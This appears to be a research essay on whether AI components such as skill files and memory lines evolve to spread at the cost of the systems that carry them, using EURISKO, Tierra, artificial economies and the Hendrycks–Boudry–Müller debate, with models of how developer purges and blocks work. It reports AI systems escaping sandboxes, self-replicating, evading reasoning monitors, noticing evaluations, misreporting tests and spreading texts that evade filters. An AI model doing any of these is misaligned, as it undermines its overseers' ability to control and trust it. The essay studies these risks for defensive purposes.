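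Even circulating texts might improve without selection. A third commenter pointed out that an AI system with a good model of its audience could write a more persuasive message. Douglas replied that reasoning and selection can work together, but that selection accounts for most of the improvement in human culture. People's methods of preparing food, for example, worked even though people didn't know why. Douglas expects selection to account for much of the improvement with AI as well, but is very unsure. The answer probably depends on feedback. A model that can see which messages succeeded may make more progress in ten attempts than blind variation would in thousands, as the breeding experiments suggest. Without such feedback, the only sign that a guess was good is that the message spreads.

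### Evidence that would show selection

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a population of AI systems by the behaviours of two lineages, f₁ and f₂, and the share q that belongs to the first. The average behaviour is then qf₁ + (1 − q)f₂. If q changes to q′ over one generation, and the two behaviours change by Δf₁ and Δf₂, the average changes by

(q′ − q)(f₁ − f₂) + q′Δf₁ + (1 − q′)Δf₂

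As in the Price equation, the first term covers changes in the lineages' shares of the copies, and the rest covers changes within the lineages. Suppose f is the strength of a seed's request to be reposted, on a scale from 0 to 5. Lineage 1 scores 3, lineage 2 scores 1, and lineage 1 has 20% of the copies, so the average is 1.4. If lineage 1 grows to 50%, the average rises to 2.0. It would also rise to 2.0 if the shares stayed the same and a model update raised every new seed's score by 0.6. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know which seeds descend from which.

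Researchers can trace lineages when copies contain marks that are unlikely to arise twice, such as an odd spelling mistake. They can also plant marks themselves. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) followed marks through successive rewrites of agents' tool files. Predictions of which marks would survive were slightly more accurate when they took selection into account. The Brier score (the average squared error of a predicted probability) fell by 0.013, with an uncertainty interval of 0.001 to 0.024, so the improvement may have been close to zero.

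Researchers also need to count generations separately from copies. A text copied a million times in one generation has had no chance to adapt, whereas one with a few hundred copies over 30 generations might have. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes real transmission from AI agents to their successors, but without this kind of evidence. Agents used an improvised message board to share attack techniques, and later agents in separate evaluation exercises picked up goals from the old posts. The case includes no count of competing versions, and the paper acknowledges that the full mechanics it describes "are not at work yet".

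Finally, some feature of the text has to predict how many copies it leaves. The researcher should choose the feature before looking at the results, since among a hundred features at least one will nearly always correlate with the number of copies by chance. The prediction also has to hold among texts with similar sources and audiences. An experiment can make these similar by assigning versions to agents at random. The experiment also needs a neutral condition like the one in the market study, where agents rewrite and copy texts but the copies that continue are picked at random.

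Spiral seeds are a harder case because nobody assigned them to users at random, but many of the posts are public and dated. A researcher could compare seeds that appeared in the same week and were meant for the same model, adjust for how many followers each account had, and check whether seeds with a given feature had more traceable descendants. Most of those descendants would also need to have the feature. If seeds with the feature had no more descendants than the others, or if new seeds without any traceable ancestor had the feature just as often, the by-product explanation would be better.

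## When spreading well means harming the system

Suppose an experiment showed that some skill files get copied more than others because of what they contain. Skill files would then meet the first three premises of the argument for selfish components: a separate route of transmission, heritable variation and differential success. They might still be good for every agent that loads them, since the version that spreads fastest may be the one that works best.

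### Helpful partners with their own route

Peas, beans and clover get much of their nitrogen from soil bacteria called rhizobia. The bacteria enter a root, and the plant grows a nodule around them and feeds them. In return, they convert nitrogen gas into ammonia, which the plant can use. Seeds don't normally carry the bacteria, so each seedling has to pick them up from the soil. When a nodule decays, some of its bacteria return to the soil, and their descendants may end up in an unrelated plant. The bacteria's route of transmission is almost completely separate from the plant's reproduction, yet in poor soil the plants grow much better with them.

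The bacteria's interests don't automatically match the plant's, because fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply. A plant's many nodules often contain different strains, so a strain that fixed nothing could live off a plant that the other strains kept healthy. In an experiment on soybeans, researchers replaced the nitrogen around some nodules with argon, which left the bacteria there with nothing to fix. Those bacteria multiplied less, apparently because the plant let less oxygen into their nodules, so a strain's success depends partly on whether it fixes nitrogen itself.

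Many of the plasmids, or DNA rings, that bacteria pass to their neighbours carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Suppose a plasmid slows its host's growth by 5% and reaches two new hosts for every 100 carriers. Without the antibiotic, it fails the condition b > s, and the number of carriers shrinks by 3% a generation relative to other bacteria. If a dose of antibiotic halves the growth of bacteria without the plasmid and doesn't affect carriers, the same plasmid benefits its host, with no change in its DNA. Carriers then leave 1.9 times as many descendants as other bacteria, even before the plasmid spreads to new hosts.

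A plasmid can also help and harm its host at once. The plasmid R1 carries antibiotic resistance genes, but it makes its host produce a poison and a short-lived antidote. If the cell divides and one daughter doesn't get the plasmid, the antidote runs out first and the poison kills that daughter. Whether R1 is a selfish component depends on which of these features is considered.

### The missing condition

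The argument for selfish components therefore needs its fourth premise, that the features that make a variant spread better also lower its host's performance. We can measure this with the Price equation. Let Z be the performance of a copy's host, and let w be the number of new copies that the copy leaves, divided by the average. If later copies affect their hosts as earlier ones did, average performance changes by Cov(w, Z) each round.

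Suppose three versions of a skill file are equally common, and agents using them complete 60%, 70% and 80% of their tasks, respectively. If the versions leave 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the average number of copies, the average success rate rises by 1.3 percentage points in one round. If they instead leave 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 times the average, it falls by 1.3 points. The transmission route, the variation and the size of the differences in success are the same in both cases.

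The same feature has to cause both the spread and the harm. A negative covariance between spread and benefit to the system doesn't establish this, because the worst version might be widely copied only because its publisher is famous. A skill file's length could cause both, since a long file may look thorough to the person choosing it, and so get more installations, while leaving the agent less room for the task. But there is no reason to assume the covariance is usually negative. In the mind-virus experiments, for example, harmful messages spread less well among agents than benign ones.

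Whether a variant that spreads well helps or harms its host depends on what determines which variants get copied, and how closely that matches what the host needs. Three older artificial systems show what can happen when the match is poor. None of them used a language model, but their designers published the rules, which makes the cause of the harm easier to find.

### EURISKO and the heuristic that took credit

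*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program meant to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb for making discoveries. Each heuristic was an entry in the program's knowledge base, and heuristics could examine, alter and create other heuristics. An entry had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been. When several heuristics were relevant to a task, the program could prefer those with higher Worth.

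One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited and looked at it closely, but at first couldn't see why it was rated so highly. They eventually found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The variation came from the program's own edits to its heuristics, and the measure of success was Worth. The conflict arose because Worth also guided the program's choice of rules, so a false score could waste its effort. The evidence for a separate route of transmission is weak, because H59 stayed inside one program and Lenat reports its score but no copies of it. EURISKO could produce offspring from successful heuristics. One heuristic recommended generalising any operator with many successes, and the program made a variant of another heuristic, H12, for that reason. H59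 could have had descendants in the same way. But the evidence shows only that a part gained Worth without contributing, and there is no sign that selection built its trick step by step.

A second fault had the opposite result. A new heuristic directed the program to eliminate all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. It was itself one of the first eliminated. It would have done a great deal of harm, but the harm didn't help it persist.

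Exploiting a measure isn't always harmful. EURISKO also designed fleets for a war game set in space, and they won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This exploited a scoring rule, much as H59 did. But Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so the measure and the goal were the same.

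H59 was hard to stop because heuristics could access all of the program's code, including any safeguard the group might add. The group eventually made a small part of the code inaccessible to the heuristics.

### Tierra and the borrowed copying code

The parasites in Tierra are a better match for the whole argument, because they certainly multiplied. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a simulated computer with a memory of 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The memory soon filled up, and after that the system removed programs to free space, starting mainly with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

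Variation came from random changes to the instructions, including about one changed bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. In ordinary machine code, nearly every such change would break the program. Ray therefore designed a language in which more mutated programs would work. It had only 32 instructions, and a program found a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern instead of using a numerical address.

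The first parasites came from this method of searching. The original program had one pattern to mark its end and another to mark the start of its copying code. A one-bit mutation could turn the second pattern into the first. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying code. But Ray's system stopped programs from overwriting each other's memory while letting them run each other's instructions. If a complete program lay close enough, the offspring found that program's copying code and ran it. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

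The parasites had their own route of transmission because they could use any suitable neighbour's code to copy themselves, whether or not that neighbour reproduced. A program succeeded by leaving copies before it was removed, and where the system favoured small programs, a parasite of 45 instructions had an advantage over a host of 80. Parasites harmed hosts indirectly, by competing with them for space. Ray notes that a host lost nothing when a parasite ran its code, because the parasite used its own share of processor time. The harm was also limited because when hosts became scarce, parasites couldn't find copying code and died off until the hosts recovered.

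Later developments look much more like the result of repeated selection. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. A parasite of 51 instructions then overcame this resistance, although 14 other variants of the same length couldn't. Other programs exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, they replaced its stored location and length with their own, so the parasite's processor copied them from then on. These programs drove the parasites to extinction.

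Whether the parasites were harmful also depends on what counts as the host. With mutation switched off, Ray started a community with 20 sizes of self-copying program, and only the eight smallest remained after 30 million instructions. In a similar run with one type of parasite, 16 sizes remained, counting the parasite. These were single runs, so chance may explain part of the difference, but a component can harm individual programs while helping to keep the community varied.

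### Economies in which parts can profit for nothing

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tried to prevent this conflict by design. Their system, Hayek, was a collection of small programs, called agents, that each had some money. Before every move on a puzzle, the agents held an auction. The highest bidder paid its bid to the winner of the previous auction, made its move, and received any reward from the puzzle as well as the winning bid in the next auction. An agent with more than ten times a set starting sum created a mutated copy of itself, and the system removed agents whose money fell below their starting sum. So an agent's line could spread within the economy by gaining wealth, without anyone copying the whole economy.

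The accounting explains why this should favour useful agents. Let b_t be the winning bid in auction t, and r_t the reward that follows. The winner's profit is

r_t + b_(t+1) − b_t

Adding up the profits over n auctions gives

(r_1 + … + r_n) + b_(n+1) − b_1

Payments between agents cancel out, because what one agent pays, another receives. In the long run, the agents as a group can get richer only through rewards from the puzzle. One agent may profit from another's foolish bids, but only until the foolish bidder goes broke. An agent that buys control for 40 and sells it for 60 without earning a reward has presumably made the position more valuable to the next buyer.

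The argument depends on three conditions: everything belongs to some agent, all deals are voluntary, and agents can't create money. Baum and Durdanovic name EURISKO and Tierra among the systems without such property rights. Another example is John Holland's classifier systems, in which many rules act at once and usually share the reward. Suppose four rules together earn 100, or 25 each. A fifth rule then joins and interferes, lowering the total reward to 90. Each rule now gets 18, so the fifth gains 18 while making the system worse.

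Baum and Durdanovic also broke their own rules on purpose. When they let money enter the system without a reward from the puzzle, the agents evolved to exploit that leak and didn't solve the hard problems. In another test, they weakened ownership. Normally, an agent in control could outbid the others at no cost, because it paid itself. They replaced this with a lottery in which a higher bid only improved the chance of winning. The intact system learned to copy nearly any stack of 200 coloured blocks, but the altered one never managed more than six. The first test is clearer evidence that agents can harm the system, because the lottery also made sequences of moves less reliable, which alone could have ruined performance.

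Language-model prompts can now compete in the same kind of economy. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), the agents share one fixed language model but have different prompts, and each agent has its own wealth and makes bids. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* lists mathematics, finance and hardware design among the system's uses. The payment rule could determine whether prompts evolve to be useful. Paying every prompt active when a task succeeded would recreate the problem with Holland's rules.

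EURISKO and the artificial economies resemble the worms with defective mitochondria, because their parts did well inside a single host and didn't need to reach others. Only Tierra's parasites depended on reaching new hosts. In all three systems, a part could gain without contributing. Lenat's group could remove that opportunity by changing a few rules, and so could Baum and Durdanovic.

### Whether "selfish" adds anything when people choose

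Success in these systems was measured automatically. But people choose many AI components themselves, and Boudry and Friederich argue that the idea of selfish replicators explains very little when they do.

Boudry and Friederich argue that biologists take the gene's point of view to find something that lasts long enough to benefit from evolution. Organisms die after one generation, but stretches of DNA persist as copies, so biologists can treat the DNA as if it pursued its own survival. Boudry and Friederich accept that describing a cocker spaniel's genes this way would be technically correct, but they call it "rather gratuitous" because breeders' taste already explains the floppy ears. They also warn against inferring that animals are selfish because their genes are, since breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient.

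A harder test is a component that people choose because it is pleasant to use, even though it harms the wider system. Suppose each programmer at a company picks a prompt for the AI agent that reviews their code. With version A, the agent lets 8 faults through in every 100 changes. With version B, it praises the programmer, raises fewer objections, and lets 12 through. Each month, every 100 copies of A lead to 20 new copies, and every 100 of B lead to 50. If B starts with a tenth of the copies, it reaches half in about ten months, and the average rises from 8.4 faults per 100 changes to 10. The faults end up in software that everyone shares, so the people who choose B hardly notice the harm from their own choice.

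Boudry and Friederich are right that the programmers' tastes explain why B spreads. But nobody wanted more faults, and human choice didn't prevent them. B fits the definition of a selfish component because selection favoured it for spreading even though it harms its host system. Flat-faced dogs are a real example. Breeders like flat faces, so the genes for them have spread, and many of the dogs have trouble breathing.

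The gene's point of view may even help predict what happens next. If the company banned flattery, we would expect versions that pleased programmers in ways the ban didn't cover to spread. Boudry and Friederich allow for this. They think the replicator's viewpoint is useful for superstitions, fads and other habits that people copy without much thought, and they accept that competition can produce results that nobody intended. They also say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people can breed for aggression. The example doesn't refute their main conclusion, that selection by people needn't produce AI systems that seek power. For components, the outcome depends on whether the people choosing them can see the harm and have a reason to avoid it.

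Garson (2022), in *Do Transposable Elements Have Functions of Their Very Own?*, suggests a different condition. A selected feature has a function only if the things being selected affect each other's access to a shared resource. The condition is meant to exclude cases like clay crystals, which can grow, split and pass on the pattern of their layers. Some patterns may grow faster than others, but it would be odd to say that a pattern exists for the purpose of growing. Some transposable elements seem to meet the condition, because one family apparently changes the DNA at its insertion site in a way that keeps a rival family out. Lines of text that compete for limited space in a system prompt might also meet it, regardless of who selects them. The condition is stricter than selection alone, because selection doesn't require scarcity.

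### Three sources of a harmful component

A component can also become harmful without selection. A person may design it to do harm, or a capable model may write it that way because the harm serves one of the model's goals.

Lewontin's conditions matter only for selection, which has no foresight and so has to build up a harmful feature over many rounds of copying. A designer can work out the result in advance and put the whole mechanism into the first copy. Someone who writes a computer virus does this, so the virus can do its damage even if all its copies are identical, or if it never spreads beyond one machine.

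A capable model can supply the foresight in the same way. Suppose an agent's task is to get its code accepted, and it works out that a false note about test results would persuade the other agents. It can write the note without any earlier versions to improve on. Boudry and Friederich mention, but set aside, the related argument that an advanced AI system might try to stay in operation and gather resources without having evolved to, because both help with almost any goal. They also consider an AI system that hides its selfish aims from its developers, which they count as Darwinian only if the selfishness built up gradually over many generations. They admit that this distinction would be little comfort in a catastrophe.

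Boudry (2026) argues in *What Does AI Want?* that current language models only appear to deceive. A moth benefits from deceptive markings because they affect how many copies of its genes survive, but a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. However, a file that the model writes or loads may get copied more if it misleads people. For example, people might install a skill file more often because its description exaggerates what it can do. By Boudry's standard, the deception could then serve the file even if it does nothing for the model. Boudry also accepts that apparent deception can be worrying by itself.

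The three sources would leave different traces and call for different remedies.

| Source of the harm | What it needs | Likely trace | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among variants | Heredity, many rounds of copying, and features that increase both spread and harm | A line of descent in which harm and copying rise together | Stopping the copying, or changing what gets copied |
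| A human designer | One person with the skill and access | Harm that is complete in the first copy | Removing the file and the person's access |
| A capable model | A goal that the harm would serve | Similar files with no common ancestor | Changing the model or its goal, since it could rewrite a deleted file |

Real cases may combine them. A program that was rewriting its own rules appears to have produced H59's trick in one step, and the scoring system then rewarded it. A person could also write a harmful text that agents later edit while passing it on, as sometimes happened in the 20-hop experiment. To find out whether selection had added to the harm, a researcher would have to give the original and edited versions to similar agents and compare the damage.

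## How strong developers' selection is by comparison

Developers can act against a harmful component, such as a skill file, by deleting it from a shared collection, retraining the model that follows it, or withdrawing the product that loads it. The fifth premise of the argument for selfish components is that such measures are too weak to cancel the component's advantage. Most of what researchers have written about this comes from a debate about whole AI systems that began in 2023.

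### Whether AI systems are bred or wild

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI agents will vary, new versions will resemble the ones that companies built them from, and companies will adopt some agents more than others. Useful agents will spread, but agents that only appear useful may spread too. Firms will tend to keep an agent that is hard to switch off, perhaps because their daily operations depend on it. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law also has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often get better results.

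Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps an AI system's information spread, often at others' expense, with or without intent. An agent that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed often qualifies, even if it has no concept of a person. This definition makes it easier to conclude that AI systems will be selfish, but the conclusion is less alarming because an ordinary useful product could meet the definition.

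Developers could presumably reject selfish systems, since they choose what to build and sell, but Hendrycks argues that competition largely determines their choices. If one company trains selfish traits out of its agent and loses performance, a rival can sell the selfish version. After release, people may depend on an agent too heavily to give it up. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. His argument is almost entirely verbal, and *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called for a formal model. Without one, it is hard to say how strong competition must be to override developers' preferences.

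Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Dog breeding counts as natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but only blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing, tends to produce selfish creatures. Owners often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding, so selection has made many breeds meek.

A population is domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated by this standard, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations.

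Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition always rewards the dangerous product. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, which has specific, well-understood ways to fail. A harmful AI component can also be harder to notice than a plane crash, since a firm may never find out that a line in a memory file has made its agents worse.

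Companies borrow improvements from each other, which tangles the lines of descent and, they argue, weakens natural selection among AI systems. But borrowing also gives components a way into new hosts, so it may strengthen natural selection among components.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control weakens. The three researchers expect selfish replication in ecosystems to reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable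 AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they consider catastrophe less likely in a breeder scenario and accept that self-improving systems still mostly run in sandboxes (closed test environments).

Müller and colleagues agree with Boudry and Friederich about what makes evolution dangerous, but disagree about how close AI is to that kind of evolution. They object that the comparison with breeding assumes a single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers.

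Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers with their own preferences produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages, often without any plan. Varied preferences also make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. If a platform selects for engagement, the harm comes from people's wish for profit, as with addictive cigarettes.

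Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection. But the fifth premise depends on whether anyone removes the harm, and many selectors may be worse at removing it than a single selector. If nine out of ten skill collections delete a harmful file, agents that use the tenth can bring it back to the others.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Better coding agents may also be better at modifying themselves, so the process has no obvious end point. Müller and colleagues see it as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the two sets of coding problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, that largely determine which agents have offspring. That makes the program a breeder system by either side's definition. But a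 part can still exploit a score that people designed, as H59 did in EURISKO.

The journal published a comment by Boudry and a reply to it in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or spread to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They claim that this makes an ecosystem possible, but not that it was evolution. They also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty doesn't justify delaying action when the damage could be irreversible.

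Boudry objects that this principle tends to ignore the benefits of a new technology, and blames it for deaths from coal pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. But he too would ban the release of self-replicating agents. The dispute matters less for components, because some precautions take almost no effort, such as adding a paragraph that instructs agents not to pass on texts containing requests to spread them.

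### Selecting for ability and for control

Müller and colleagues have a deeper objection to the comparison with breeding. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect people's control over their reproduction. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could make their systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

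A small model shows what they disagree about. Let X be a version's ability and Y how controllable it is. Suppose developers reward both, so that the relative number of later versions based on it is

w = 1 + a(X − X̄) + b(Y − Ȳ)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two preferences, and X̄ and Ȳ are the current averages. If later versions inherit their controllability, the average changes by

ΔȲ = Cov(w, Y) = a·Cov(X, Y) + b·Var(Y)

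Müller and colleagues in effect expect the covariance between ability and controllability, Cov(X, Y), to be negative, but judging by chess programs, it can be zero. Hendrycks argues in effect that competition keeps b, the strength of selection for controllability, small. If both traits have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, controllability rises only if b is more than half of a, the strength of selection for ability. Developers can therefore make their systems more controllable even if ability and control conflict, provided they care enough about control and can measure it.

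Recent models show that developers can do so for faults they know about. In response to an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

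But a new model can be worse than others in some respects. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions in system prompts to assert things it knew were false. An external testing partner also saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

These results all concern whole models. They show how much one host model can differ from the next, but they don't measure selection against a text or file that moves between models.

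Müller and colleagues argue that tests of complex AI systems are bound to be "phenotypic", meaning that they examine behaviour rather than its underlying causes, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 99% chance of missing it. If people use the system ten million times a day, the failure will occur about ten times a day. Even passing all of 1,000 tests doesn't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, since a system with that rate would do so about 5% of the time.

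Boudry answers that breeders always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich note that the method sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. Still, it usually worked, because a dog that is gentle when a breeder watches it is usually gentle at home.

That may be less true of language models. The AI news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its written reasoning, much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, that it was being evaluated, and that the outside tester Apollo Research thought this made its tests less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* found that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when researchers told them to. A model that reads a text in a memory file can recognise a test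 even though the text itself can't, and might follow the text only outside the laboratory.

A simpler gap in developers' selection matters more for components. Developers usually test a new model with clean files, so a harmful line circulating among users can't affect the result.

### A cancer that breeders never chose

Dogs have a parasite in the same position. Canine transmissible venereal tumour is a cancer whose living cells pass from one dog to another, mostly during mating. All such tumours today descend from the cells of a single animal that lived several thousand years ago. Over the same period, people bred dogs for hunting, herding, guarding and company, but nobody bred the tumour. Its cells don't get into eggs or sperm, so puppies don't inherit it, and a breeder who keeps the best of a litter doesn't affect which tumour cells spread.

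In this case, a cell line from a dog has gone feral while many of its hosts remain domesticated. Similarly, a company could decide exactly which AI models to build and release, so that every model was domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, while lines of text moved between the models' memory files without anyone's approval.

Owners can still stop the tumour in other ways. A dog seldom catches it if it never roams and mates only with partners a vet has examined. The disease has become rare in countries where people restrict their dogs' movements, but remains common in many places with large stray populations. Chemotherapy cures most treated dogs but doesn't help the dogs they have already infected.

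Choosing which AI model to release is like choosing puppies, restricting what agents can save and send is like keeping a dog on a lead, and cleaning an infected file is like chemotherapy. A developer can be excellent at choosing models without doing either of the other two.

Developers do have an advantage over breeders. Breeders would need many generations to make dogs resistant to a disease, whereas a developer can retrain a model in months and give its resistance to every agent that runs on it. But those agents also share weaknesses, so a text that gets past one will probably get past many others.

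### Purges and blocks

The strength of developers' selection depends partly on how often it acts. A developer may take months to train and release a new model, and agents that share files could copy a line many thousands of times in that time. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can screen every request, and this selection acts as often as the agents do.

Suppose that each agent with a harmful memory line passes it to 0.3 new agents a day, on average, and that one carrier in ten loses it each day. These numbers are only illustrative. The number of carriers then grows 1.2-fold a day. Over 90 days, if there are always new hosts available, it grows by a factor of

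1.2⁹⁰ ≈ 13 million

Even if a developer searches every file once a quarter and deletes 99% of the copies, the line still becomes about 130,000 times as common each quarter. It makes up the loss from each purge in about 25 days.

More generally, if a line grows g-fold a day and a purge removes a fraction f of the copies every T days, the purges keep it from growing only if

(1 − f)·gᵀ ≤ 1

For g = 1.2, the required share depends heavily on the interval:

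| Time between purges | Growth in that time | Share each purge must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.2-fold | 17% |
| 7 days | 3.6-fold | 72% |
| 30 days | 237-fold | 99.6% |
| 90 days | 13 million-fold | All but one copy in 13 million |

A crude filter that removes a fifth of the copies every day therefore does better than a very thorough search every three months.

Another option is to block transmission. A carrier in this example passes the line on 0.3 times a day and keeps it for ten days on average, so its reproduction number is R = 0.3 × 10 = 3. Blocking more than two thirds of transmissions brings R below 1. If a measure blocks 80%, R falls to 0.6, the number of carriers shrinks by 4% a day, and about 2.5% of them are left after 90 days. The developer doesn't have to find any carriers to do this. Deleting copies can also bring R below 1, but it has to be continuous and fast. One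 carrier in ten already loses the line each day, so software would have to clean more than another fifth of them daily, which means reaching each carrier in less than five days on average.

The number of available hosts limits the line's spread. Suppose there are a million agents and an agent can pick up the line again after losing it. Transmissions to agents that already have the line add no carriers, so the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 1/R, or two thirds of all agents when R = 3. A quarterly purge of 99% reduces the carriers from about 667,000 to 6,700. They recover to nine tenths of their former number in about five weeks, so the line is close to its maximum for more than half of every quarter. The block that lowers R to 0.6 would eliminate the line.

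The example assumes a line that spreads well, but it isn't clear that any text has spread that well outside a laboratory. On Moltbook, the self-spreading posts seem to have died out soon after their sources stopped posting. R was probably below 1 there without any purge. If so, even weak selection by developers would be strong enough.

### Which copies a developer can reach

A developer's measures also differ in how many copies they affect. When a company retrains the model behind an online service, it can change all the agents that use the service at once. But the agents' memory files may be on their owners' machines, and the company sees a line from them only when an agent includes it in a request. If people run a model with published weights on their own computers, its developer sees nothing of this use and can't take the model back.

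Even a perfect block can fail to stop a harmful line from spreading if it covers too few agents. Suppose that 60% of agents run on models that never pick up the line, and that agents meet at random. Then 60% of attempted transmissions fail, which reduces R from 3 to 1.2, so the line keeps spreading among the rest. Coverage has to exceed two thirds to bring R below 1 and stop the spread. If the unprotected agents mostly meet each other, because they share a platform or a skill collection, R among them stays close to 3 however many agents elsewhere are protected.

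This gives Müller and colleagues' point about many selectors more force for components than for whole systems. Boudry is right that varied preferences make it unlikely that every AI system will become selfish, but a harmful component can still spread if one group of hosts is large enough to keep R above 1.

A company's control over its models may still matter more than its lack of control over the text. OpenAI could end the wave of spiral personas without deleting the seeds, because most of the cases depended on its models. If a text worked on many companies' models, it would be much harder to leave it with none that it worked on.

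### Control that selects for resistance

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will select for ways around the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI systems hard to eliminate. He expects a long contest without a permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

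By the same calculation as before, repeated purges can make resistance common even if it slows growth. Suppose one copy in 10,000 has a wording that the developer's search always misses, but that is slightly less persuasive, so these copies multiply 1.15-fold a day instead of 1.2-fold. Over 90 days, the ordinary version grows 46 times as much as the resistant one, but a 99% purge then cuts it by a factor of 100. The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies therefore rises about 2.2-fold each quarter, and resistant copies outnumber ordinary ones after 12 purges, or three years.

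If the developer carries out the same purge every 30 days, the resistant version gains 28-fold on the ordinary one each month and is in the majority after the third purge. The ordinary version still grows about 2.4-fold a month, so monthly purges bring resistance much sooner without stopping either version. However, resistance may slow growth too much for purges to favour it. If the resistant wording grew only 1.1-fold a day, monthly purges would still favour it but quarterly ones would not.

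Developers can try to use defenses that a text can evade only by becoming less likely to spread. A search for particular phrases is easy to evade, because the wording of a text can change while its request to be copied remains. A warning against passing on such requests, like the one Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, is harder to evade, because the request is often what makes the text spread.

A block that keeps R well below 1 also leaves few copies in which resistance could arise. With R = 0.6, each new arrival leads to only 2.5 copies on average, including itself. With R = 3, copies can keep multiplying until they run out of hosts, and each copy is another chance for a resistant wording to appear. New arrivals can still bring resistance from outside, since a person or a capable model can keep sending improved versions.

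The "absolute and complete" human control of AI reproduction that Müller and colleagues call for is therefore not always necessary. Smallpox vaccination never reached everyone, yet it ended the disease. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated, so such successes are rare. But incomplete control can work if every variant likely to arise has an R below 1.

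### Judging whether a deployment can evolve

To put the distinction between breeders and ecosystems into practice, someone has to decide which of the two a given deployment resembles. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which examines the whole system around a model for five properties:

- *Replication.* Agents can copy themselves or start new instances without a person's approval.
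- *Heredity.* Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist into later versions.
- *Variation.* The system can rewrite, fine-tune or merge its parts, or make new tools.
- *Selection pressure.* Rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales, survival or success at evading controls affect which versions continue.
- *Access to the environment.* Agents can use browsers, command lines, cloud servers, robots or an institution's own procedures.

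A company might run 200 coding agents that share a folder of skill files. The agents can edit the files, and they load the ones that have been used most. Later agents inherit the edits, so the folder has heredity and variation, and the usage count creates selection pressure. If the agents can also run commands and install files from the internet, they have access to the environment. But the company alone decides how many agents to run, so an assessor who looked only for agents that copy themselves would find no replication, even though the skill files replicate. The assessor needs to check each component separately for replication.

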